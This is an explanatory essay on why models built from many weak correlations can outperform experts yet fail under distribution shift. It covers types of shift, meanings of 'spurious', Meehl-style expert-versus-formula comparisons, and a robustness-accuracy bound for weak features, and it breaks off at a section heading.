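# Why models built on many weak correlations can beat experts and then fail when the data change

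## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that takes measurements of a case and estimates something unknown about it, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a photograph shows a cow. Developers usually collect past cases with known outcomes, called the *training data*, and use an algorithm to find the rule that fits those cases best. Each measurement the rule uses is called a *feature*. A pneumonia model might use many thousands of features, including age, temperature, smoking history and the brightness of every point on a chest X-ray. Most of these are *weak predictors*, meaning that each one alone predicts the outcome only slightly better than chance.

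Models built on many weak correlations often do better than experts. Statistical formulas have tended to outperform specialists in comparisons of the two, and *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) cites several papers that claim better-than-human performance in medical diagnosis. Yet the same kind of model can lose much of its accuracy when the data change. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with real changes of place, time or population, includes a model that looks for tumour tissue on microscope slides. It classified 93.2% of slides correctly at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 70.3% at another hospital. The puzzle is how one model can both outperform experts and lose so much accuracy on new data.

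### Environments and accuracy

An *environment* is a setting that produces data, such as a hospital, a state, a year or a camera site. Suppose a developer pools patient records from hospitals A and B and picks the model with the lowest average error on the pool. This is ordinary training, technically called *empirical risk minimisation*. The model's *in-distribution accuracy* is its accuracy on new patients from A and B. Its *out-of-distribution accuracy* is its accuracy on patients from hospital C, which supplied no training data. Testing the finished model at C is *external validation*. Any difference between C's data and the training data is a *distribution shift*. For example, C's patients may be older.

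Routine tests usually measure only in-distribution performance. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that researchers commonly shuffle their examples before splitting them into training and test sets. Shuffling makes the two sets alike and discards the record of which patterns varied from source to source.

### Three ways the data can change

Write X for the features and Y for the outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by splitting the joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each combination of features and outcome, in two ways:

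P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the features. In *covariate shift*, the mix of features, P(X), changes but P(Y|X) does not. In *label shift*, the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but P(X|Y) stays the same. In *concept shift*, P(Y|X) itself changes. For example, a hospital that predicts pneumonia from fever alone would see covariate shift if it opened a fever clinic, label shift during a pneumonia epidemic, and concept shift if it began counting only laboratory-confirmed cases as pneumonia.

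| | Training data | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever | 32% | 64% | 50% | 32% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 20% | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| Pneumonia among the feverish | 50% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Pneumonia among the rest | 6% | 6% | 20% | 3% |
| Fever among pneumonia patients | 80% | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| Fever among other patients | 20% | 49% | 20% | 27% |

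After covariate shift, the old rule is still right for each patient, but a model can do badly if the new inputs fall where it had little training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. Label shift makes the estimates wrong, but arithmetic can correct them. The odds of pneumonia rose fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1, so multiplying every patient's odds by four gives the right answer. For feverish patients, odds of 1:1 become 4:1, or a probability of 80%. Concept shift is harder to detect because the share of feverish patients is the same as before, so anyone monitoring only the inputs would miss the change.

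Sources define these terms differently. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed, which the table treats as a by-product of covariate shift. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) reserves "concept shift" for cases where the mix of inputs stays the same, but Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), sets no such condition. The broader sense is more useful because a real move between hospitals can change everything at once. Strictly, it includes label shift too, but label shift keeps its own name because it is much easier to correct.

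### Four ways a feature can relate to an outcome

A *causal feature* influences the outcome, as smoking influences the risk of pneumonia. An *anticausal feature* is one that the outcome influences, such as the fever that pneumonia causes. Both kinds of feature help predict the outcome. But paracetamol lowers a fever without treating the pneumonia, so a normal temperature is much weaker evidence of health at a hospital where most patients take paracetamol before they arrive.

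Two features can also share a cause, as in walking frame ← frailty → pneumonia. If nobody records frailty, it is a *hidden confounder*, and walking frames will predict pneumonia until a hospital gives them to everyone over seventy. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes per head, which rise together across countries. National wealth is a likely shared cause.

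In the last relation, no arrow connects the feature and the outcome, and they correlate only because of how the data were collected. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives the example of a dataset limited to films with many reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will look like the better genre. Chance can also produce such a correlation in a small sample.

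Arjovsky and colleagues use a small numerical model to show why the direction of causation matters. A cause X₁ produces Y, and Y produces an effect X₂, with random noise at each step. One number, σ², sets both the variance of X₁ and the variance of the noise in Y, while the noise in X₂ has variance 1. Least-squares regression of Y on both features then gives the cause a weight of 1/(σ²+1) and the effect a weight of σ²/(σ²+1). In an environment where σ² = 10, the effect gets 10/11 of the weight, because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. In one where σ² = 20, it gets 20/21. Regression on the cause alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in both environments. A relation that is the same in every environment considered is called an *invariant relation*.

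The causal direction between a model's input and the outcome it predicts is not always obvious. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal, since they infer causes from observed effects. In a dialogue in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, one speaker replies that most image labels come from people who looked at the image, so the image causes the label. The answer seems to depend on what counts as the outcome. When a pneumonia model predicts what a radiologist wrote about an X-ray, the X-ray is a cause of the outcome, but when it predicts the result of a laboratory test on the patient, the X-ray and the test result are both effects of the disease.

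### A cue that is right 90% of the time, then 10%

Suppose half of all cases are positive and two yes-or-no cues are available, which make their errors independently. The causal cue agrees with the true label in 80% of cases in every environment. The other cue agrees in 90% of training cases and 10% of cases in a new environment. The cases then divide as follows.

| | Training environment | New environment |
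|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 72% | 8% |
| Only the 90/10 cue right | 18% | 2% |
| Only the causal cue right | 8% | 72% |
| Both cues wrong | 2% | 18% |

Ordinary training uses only the data in the first column. The cues conflict in 26% of these cases, and the 90/10 cue is right in 18 out of every 26 conflicts, so the rule with the lowest error always follows it. That rule scores 90% in training but 10% in the new environment, where a coin toss would score 50%. It is also overconfident there when the two cues match, because the training data justify 97% confidence but matching cues are right only 31% of the time (8 cases in 26). A rule that uses the causal cue alone scores 80% in both environments.

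A *spurious correlation* is a correlation that helps prediction in the training environments but misleads in others, as the 90/10 cue does. It becomes a *shortcut* once a trained model relies on it. If the environment never changes, using the causal rule instead lowers accuracy by ten points with no benefit. With a mixture of old and new cases, the 90/10 rule is more accurate as long as fewer than one case in eight comes from the new environment (0.9 − 0.8p = 0.8 gives p = 1/8).

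Arjovsky and colleagues ran an experiment close to this calculation. They trained a neural network to sort handwritten digits into low (0–4) and high (5–9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape could predict at most 75% of them, and coloured the images red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training produced 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test. The same training on grey images produced 73.5% on the training environments and 73.0% on the test. The researchers chose to reverse the colour cue, so the experiment doesn't show how often real cues reverse. The gap between 80% and 90% was a sign that colour was unstable, but ordinary training pooled the two environments and made no use of it.

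A correlation alone does not show how it arose. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) correlates colour with the label in images of digits in three ways: the label affects the colour, a hidden cause affects both, or colours are assigned at random and a filter then keeps mostly matching pairs. In the filtered version, shape fully determines the label, so P(Y|X) stays the same when X is the whole image, and the change in the data is a covariate shift. A model that relied on colour would still fail after this shift, although one that had learned shape perfectly would lose no accuracy.

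### Weak is not the same as spurious

A feature's strength is how well it predicts the outcome within one environment, and its stability is whether that relation still holds in another. These properties are separate, so the weakness of the features does not by itself explain such failures.

A patch of inflamed lung on an X-ray is a strong and stable sign of pneumonia. Smoking history is a weak but fairly stable sign, because it raises the risk in most places but most smokers who come to hospital have something else. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a strong but spurious feature, a photographer's signature that appears on every picture of a waterbird in a dataset and on no picture of a landbird. Within that dataset, the signature correlates perfectly with the type of bird. A weak and spurious feature might be the typeface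 of a scanner's date stamp, if one typeface is slightly more common among a hospital's pneumonia patients because the emergency ward has the newer scanner.

The two properties are easy to confuse, even in formal work. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a spurious correlation can have a coefficient of one, as the signature shows.

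So the fragility of a model with ten thousand weak predictors depends less on their weakness than on how many are spurious and whether the spurious ones share an origin. If a thousand pixels each carry a faint trace of the scanner, a new scanner changes all thousand together, and their errors add up, whereas unrelated errors would largely cancel.

### Four meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, caused by coincidence or confounding. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else. For an expanded version of their survey, *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), Bell and Wang retrieved 713 papers, screened out the irrelevant and low-quality ones, and classified 287 by the reason or reasons each gave for objecting to a correlation.

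- Generalisability (44% of papers): the correlation does not hold on unseen data.
- Relevance (36%): the feature has nothing to do with the task.
- Harmfulness (28%): using the correlation hurts someone.
- Human-likeness (18%): a person doing the task would not use it.

Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition.

All four objections can apply at once, as they do to a pneumonia model that Bell and Wang discuss. Its developers found that it had picked up on the metal token that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token is irrelevant to the disease, its link to pneumonia may not hold at another hospital, no physician would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could injure a patient.

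In other cases the objections do not all apply. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive, and that correlation is stable, but a filter that uses it will also delete innocent comments. A résumé screener that accurately copies human recruiters' decisions will also copy their prejudices.

The definition given with the 90/10 cue is closest to generalisability, and it differs from the statistical definition in both directions. Tidal range predicts how bright the night is because the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, but the relation is dependable, so it is not spurious in the sense used from here on. A causal feature, meanwhile, can become less predictive when circumstances change, as exposure to a virus does once everyone has a vaccine. Bell and Wang identify a weakness in the definition. Every correlation fails in some imaginable environment, so requiring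 correlations to hold everywhere would make all of them spurious. Calling a correlation spurious therefore means little without specifying the environments in which it should hold.

### What "outperform" and "fail" are measured against

To claim fairly that a model outperforms specialists, researchers need to test both on the same new cases and report what information each had. They also need to score both against an outcome that does not come from the specialists themselves. If radiologists' readings serve as the true answer, a model can at best agree with them, but it can outperform them if the answer comes from a biopsy or a later death.

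Measuring failure also requires a baseline, and the obvious one, the model's score on the original data, can mislead. The fall from 93.2% to 70.3% on tumour slides compares different slides, and the second hospital's may simply be harder to read. *WILDS* gives the example of a model trained on photographs of European fields that has to find wheat heads in North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder for any model to pick out. *WILDS* therefore compares the original model with a second one, trained on a mixture that included the new fields. On the same photographs, the second model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%, a gap that harder photographs cannot explain.

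The comparison should also include experts, because a model can lose accuracy and still beat them. For example, a model that drops from 90% to 80% accuracy in a new hospital still outperforms doctors who score 75% there.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes another kind of failure, in which overall accuracy can be high while accuracy for particular subgroups is unacceptably low. In the *WILDS* data on toxic online comments, ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% for the group with the lowest accuracy.

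The last comparison is with chance, which gives about 50% accuracy on a two-way choice. The tumour model had lost accuracy, but at 70.3% it still did better than guessing. The coloured-digit model scored 17.1%, so it would have done better with every answer reversed.

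## Comparisons of experts with statistical formulas

Since the 1920s, researchers have compared how well experts and formulas make predictions, mostly about people, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or a student will get good grades. The American psychologist Paul Meehl set the standard form for these comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The researcher gives an expert and a formula the same facts about the same people, gets a prediction from each, and checks which was right more often. The expert weighs the facts informally, which Meehl called *clinical* prediction, while the formula combines them by a fixed rule, so the same facts always give the same answer.

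*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates Meehl's two ground rules for comparing experts with formulas. Both should have exactly the same data, and the formula should get no credit for fitting chance patterns in the cases used to build it. Researchers meet the second rule by testing the formula on new cases, fixing its weights in advance or using a very large sample. They often break the first rule, usually by giving the expert extra information, such as an interview. This makes a win for the formula more convincing, but a win for the expert may be due to the extra information.

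These comparisons test how well people combine facts, not how well they gather them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 case in which Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the right outcome category, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The therapy staff also judged how well the treatment had worked, which probably raised the psychiatrists' score. Even so, adding up the impressions by rule predicted outcomes far better than discussing them in a meeting.

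### The record from 1928 to 2000

The earliest known comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and gave each man a point for every favourable one. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

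Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. By Recht's figures, the points tally was correct for about 86% of the men it expected to succeed, and the psychiatrists for about 85% and 80%. For the men expected to fail, the tally was correct about 51% of the time, and the psychiatrists about 30% and 51%. Grove and Meehl put the psychiatrists a little ahead on successes and well behind on failures. The results were fairly close by either account, but the tally made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

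By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 studies comparing experts with formulas, and experts had clearly won none of them. The largest later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In one count, given by Grove and Meehl, formulas won 64 studies, clinicians won 8 and 64 were rough ties. A win meant a gap of about ten percentage points, such as 60% against 50%. Formulas therefore rarely lost to experts, but they tied as often as they won. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie still favours the formula because it costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at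 least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

The eight studies in which clinicians beat the formulas had no field or type of clinician in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. Neither experience nor years of training made much difference. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the data included interviews, which is surprising if interviews draw on their skill. Dawes and colleagues point to some exceptions in medicine. In a 1989 study of intensive care, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, which had less information. A later version of the system outperformed doctors' judgment.

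Recht argues that the scoring itself favours formulas. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them relapse. A rule that sees only the record must give all 100 the same probability, p. If the researcher scores each prediction by its squared error, the average is

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²

which is lowest at p = 0.3, the relapse rate itself. An expert who says 50% for everyone scores 0.25 instead of 0.21, and one whose estimates drift up and down for reasons unrelated to relapse also does worse than 0.21. The same reasoning applies to every group of patients with matching records, so the best possible prediction from the record is always a function of past rates, provided that future patients resemble past ones.

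Recht concludes that formulas win "almost by definition". That seems too strong, since whoever builds the formula has to estimate the rates from limited data, and can estimate them so badly that an expert predicts better. The requirement that future patients resemble past ones matters even more. Recht notes that formulas quickly lose accuracy as populations change, and that some medical risk scores go unchanged for decades although they stop working well within years.

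### How crude a formula can be

The standard way to build a formula is regression, which finds the weights that best fit past outcomes. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared regression with three cruder methods, using analyses he did with Bernard Corrigan. All of them put the features on a common scale, multiply each by a weight and add the results.

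- *Copied weights* come from the judge. The researcher runs a regression on the judge's predictions instead of the real outcomes, and uses the resulting formula in the judge's place.
- *Random weights* have the right direction, so a higher test score always counts in an applicant's favour, but a random size. Dawes and Corrigan averaged the results of 10,000 such formulas for each dataset.
- *Equal weights* treat every feature as equally important.

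The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. "Regression on new cases" means that the researchers set the weights using some cases and tested them on others. "Best fit" means that they used the same cases for both, so no formula of this kind can achieve a higher correlation on those data.

| What was predicted | Judges | Copied weights | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Best fit |
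|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given | .97 |

For the psychiatric diagnoses, 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 patients from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For the grades, 80 students at the University of Illinois and 41 at the University of Oregon judged the same 90 Illinois graduate students from ten facts, including test scores and ratings by peers. The faculty ratings were of students admitted to Oregon's psychology department, and the formulas used three facts: test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college was. In the last study, people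 estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses based on each ellipse's size, shape and shade of grey.

Equal weights beat the judges in all five datasets, and random weights beat them in four and tied in the fifth. The judges who predicted grades were students, not experienced experts. The .19 for Oregon's admissions committee is also based on only 23 people, because the committee had changed its rating scale. But the 29 psychologists were professionals, and only 5 of them did better than equal weights.

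More surprisingly, equal weights also beat regression in three of the four datasets that allow the comparison. Dawes attributes this to sample size. Regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per feature before its weights predict new data better than equal weights. Equal weights did better on the grades data, which had 9 cases per feature, while regression did much better on the psychiatric data, which had 78. The faculty ratings were near the borderline, with about 18.

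Crude weights can work this well because the exact size of each weight matters little once its sign is right. If X and Y are unrelated features on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80. Adding features also lets some of their separate errors cancel.

A formula still needs someone who knows which features to include and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought experts were good at this but bad at combining the features. In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and also rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded predicted survival.

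### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

In all five datasets, formulas fitted to the judges' decisions predicted outcomes better than the judges did, even though no outcome data were used to fit them. The usual explanation is that the formulas are more consistent than the judges. A tired admissions officer may give an applicant a lower rating on Friday than he would have on Monday. A regression on hundreds of the officer's decisions captures his general policy and leaves out these variations.

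A formula copied from a judge also loses any insights that a weighted sum can't express. Dawes and colleagues report that researchers have split judgments into three parts: random variation, a part that a weighted sum can reproduce, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition. Only the weighted-sum part was related to outcomes, so the formula lost nothing useful in those studies.

Still, the copied weights beat random weights in only two of the five datasets. The judges knew whether each feature was positively or negatively related to the outcome, but their sense of the features' relative importance added little or nothing to predictive accuracy.

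Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that formulas copied from experts' judgments beat the experts themselves. In 1976 Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time on average and the formulas copied from their judgments 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own formula. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then pointed out that some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after he rescaled them, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they were copied from. Neither the officers nor the formulas did especially well compared with the ratio of assets to liabilities, which alone was right for 80% of the firms.

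### Chess models that outplay their teachers

The modern version of this result uses one model of many people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next move in human games from the chess site Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The networks received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The first two learned to play at around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third did not surpass the best players in its training data.

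The improvement depended on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the people in its data do, including blunders. Near 0, it nearly always plays the most likely move, which works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that without lowering the temperature, a perfect imitator cannot beat the best of its experts, assuming that all the experts contribute equally in every position. In tests of the 1000 network, a temperature near 0 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that lowering the temperature helps mainly by removing blunders.

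A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 network failed because better players resemble each other more, and they found less variety in the moves in the higher-rated datasets. They tested only three networks, so this explanation remains a plausible guess. Their theory also assumes that the positions in the test resemble those in training.

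Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the point about mistakes more directly. They simulated experts who each knew only some of a set of fictional facts and made random errors about the rest. A language model trained on the writing of 100 experts, each right about 20% of the facts, answered over 80% of questions correctly. Because the experts' errors were scattered across different wrong answers, the right answer was usually the most common one. As Abreu and colleagues point out, real people often share misconceptions, and then a vote repeats the common error. A model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know, for example if most comments on a legal question come from lawyers.

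### Outcomes known only for people released

A parole board's decisions determine which prisoners' outcomes on parole can be observed. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1982 study in Pennsylvania, where the board granted parole in about 85% of 743 cases. None of the interviewers' ratings of the parolees correlated above .06 with any outcome over the next year. A formula using type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules did better, though still poorly, with a correlation of .22.

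The study can't show how the prisoners who were refused release would have behaved. If the interviewers correctly kept the most dangerous men in prison, their best predictions are missing from the data. Dawes and colleagues reply that this is a guess made up to explain away an awkward result, and that critics need a new guess for every study. That is a fair point about the literature as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the Pennsylvania interviewers were right about the men they kept in prison.

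Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around the problem. They studied bail hearings in New York City, where judges decide who waits for trial in jail. Some judges are much more lenient than others, although they receive similar cases. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare the algorithm's choices with the stricter judge's without guessing how any jailed person would have behaved.

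The algorithm did better. In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These larger figures depend on assumptions about jailed defendants and count failing to appear in court as crime. Judges may also care about things the algorithm didn't predict, such as how serious a new offence would be, but the estimated gains also held for violent crime.

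### Recent systems, and outcomes that resist prediction

Newer comparisons often involve language models, which can read a case history without anyone first turning it into numbers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) compared language models with doctors on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each participant started with a short summary and had to ask for further details and tests before naming a diagnosis. A system built around OpenAI's o3 model reached 85.5% accuracy at its most thorough setting, while 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged about 20%.

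The gap is huge, but the conditions were unusual. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or other outside help. Journals also choose rare, instructive cases, so we can infer little from the result about ordinary clinics, where most patients have common illnesses. The system's advantage may come as much from its breadth of knowledge as from how it combines weak evidence.

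More features do not always help, however. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including school grades and eviction, for American children and their families when the children were 15. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The teams could use any method and had nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was based on the same or a similar outcome at age nine.

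The challenge shows that thousands of weak predictors can add very little if they mostly repeat each other or if the outcome depends on things nobody measured. No experts took part, so it does not show that people would have done better. Dawes had warned in 1979 that much of a person's future depends on events that have not yet happened, such as falling in with the wrong research group. When a dean complained that a correlation of .4 with later success was nearly worthless, Dawes replied that explaining even 16% of the variation was remarkable.

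### The broken leg

Meehl raised the best-known objection to formulas in his 1954 book. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Any sensible person would overrule the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare. An expert who can spot such facts could in principle beat the formula.

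Grove and Meehl use arithmetic to show when an expert gains by overruling a formula. Suppose an expert accepts a formula's yes-or-no prediction in 80 cases out of 100 and overrules it in the other 20. Both get the same score on the 80, and exactly one of them is right in each of the 20. The expert finishes four cases ahead if right in 12 of those, and four behind if right in only 8. Experts in the published studies mostly tied or lost, so they must have been wrong at least about half the time when they disagreed with the formula.

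A broken leg is an unusual reason to overrule a formula because it is easy to see and its effect is well known. When a parole officer overrules a formula because a prisoner seems to have changed, both the change and its effect on behaviour are uncertain. Experts also tend to remember the cases in which overruling the formula would have prevented an error and forget those in which it would have caused one.

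A few studies have given people a formula's answer and let them depart from it. In one, researchers told participants that when two baseball players were compared, the one whose team finished higher had won a particular award 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups did worse than the rule alone. Dawes ran another test at Oregon, where a formula was about to start screening out weak applicants. Without telling the admissions committee, Dawes forwarded some applicants who had failed the screen but had a special strength. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission, because other applicants had similar strengths and better scores.

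These replies don't fully answer the objection. Grove and Meehl concede that rare facts of many kinds could together affect a sizeable share of people. They also point out that experts disagree with formulas for bad reasons, such as inconsistency, as well as for good ones, and that the bad reasons could make it hard to see whether experts are good at noticing broken legs. As of 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two. They advised overruling a formula only when the reason is very clear.

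The objection is stronger when the rare fact applies to everyone. If all the town's cinemas close, a person who reads the news will predict every Friday correctly, while the formula will be wrong about every regular cinema-goer. The arithmetic above doesn't apply here, because it uses the accuracy of experts and formulas in studies where no such change had occurred.

### What the contests leave untested

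Most of these studies took their training and test cases from a single university, prison system or set of hospitals, so they measure in-distribution accuracy. The older formulas also used between two and about thirty features, which people had chosen for good reasons. Choosing features by hand helps keep out cues like a scanner's date stamp, which a neural network can pick up when it learns its own cues from thousands of pixels.

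Grove and Meehl consider whether a formula from one clinic will work in another. They argue that a formula that beats clinicians by 20 percentage points in several places can lose 10 points in a new clinic and still be ahead. They add that clinicians face the same problem, since they often trained elsewhere, and that equal weights usually transfer better than weights tuned to one clinic. They support this mainly by argument, and say only that they know of no evidence against it.

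The argument works best if features become somewhat stronger or weaker in the new clinic, and worst if they change direction. Suppose a formula gives equal weight to three unrelated features, each of which correlates with the outcome at .3. Its predictions then correlate with the outcome at .52. If the three correlations change to .2, .3 and .4, the formula's correlation is still .52, and the best possible weights would reach .54. If one correlation instead changes to −.3 while the other two stay at .3, the formula's correlation falls to .17. Dawes's crude weights were robust because people had set the directions correctly, and the 90/10 cue described earlier fails because its direction reverses.

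Dawes and colleagues respond to worries about change by noting that a formula can be updated with new outcomes, whereas clinicians rarely check how their patients turned out. They cite a 1980 analysis in which the statistician Donald Rubin predicted students' grades at 82 law schools over three years. Rubin moved each school's weights part of the way towards the average for all the schools. The adjusted weights generally predicted new students' grades better than either the school's own weights from the previous year or the overall average. Pooling data from several environments can therefore help keep a formula accurate when conditions change, at least when every school keeps supplying new grades. A hospital that has just installed a model has no such record and may have to wait years to learn which predictions were right.

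## Mathematical results on adding up many weak predictors

Unlike the older formulas, a modern model may use thousands of features that nobody chose. The arithmetic of averages explains how so many features can together predict almost perfectly even if each is nearly useless alone, and which changes in the data will make the predictions fail.

### Ten thousand features that are each right 51% of the time

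Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed a simple artificial dataset. Each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of the d weak features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1, so its average is slightly above zero in positive cases and slightly below zero in negative ones. The random noise in each weak feature is independent of the noise in the others.

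Suppose there are d = 10,000 weak features, each with a signal of η = 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only about 51% of the time, because the noise is 33 times as large as the signal. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the signal at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The signal is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. In general, the accuracy is Φ(η√d), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. About 3,000 weak features are enough to match the accuracy of the strong one. This method is Dawes's equal weighting applied to much weaker features.

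If every weak feature shifts by 0.06 against the label, each feature's mean becomes −0.03y. This shift is only 6% of a feature's standard deviation, and it lowers one feature's accuracy from 51.2% to 48.8%. But the average of the features is now three of its own standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so it is right only 0.1% of the time.

Including the strong feature doesn't prevent the model from failing on moved cases. The best possible combination of all 10,001 features is right in 99.95% of ordinary cases and 0.6% of moved ones, because the weak features together typically count about six times as much as the strong one. Ordinary training also produces this kind of rule. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 when d is 10,000), a standard linear method reaches over 99% accuracy on ordinary cases and under 1% on moved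 ones. *Adversarial training*, which fits the model to cases altered in the most damaging way allowed, makes it rely on the strong feature alone and gives 95% accuracy on both.

### A limit on every possible model

Theorem 2.1 of the paper extends this result from averages to any model whatsoever. Let p be the accuracy of the strong feature. If a model is right in at least 1 − δ of ordinary cases, its accuracy is at most

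δp/(1 − p)

when an adversary can move every feature by up to 2η. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A model with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore scores at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% scores at most 76%. A model that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both.

In the proof, the adversary takes a positive case in which the strong feature is right and moves the weak features by exactly 2η, so that they point to "negative" while the strong feature still points to "positive". The altered case looks identical to an ordinary negative case in which the strong feature is wrong. No model can tell the two apart, so a model that gets the altered positive cases right must get those negative cases wrong.

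In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong feature is wrong and conflicts with the weak ones, which are right. A model that is wrong in only 1% of all cases can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. After the attack, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong in 95% of cases. The model still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of these, which gives the 19%. In the other 5%, every feature indicates the wrong answer, and a model whose 1% of errors were all in conflicts gets all of these cases wrong.

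More data or a better algorithm would not change this limit, because it comes from the overlap between the two kinds of case. The limit does depend on p, the probability that the strong feature is right. If p were 99.9%, a model could use that feature alone and be both accurate and hard to attack.

### Shared noise puts a ceiling on accuracy
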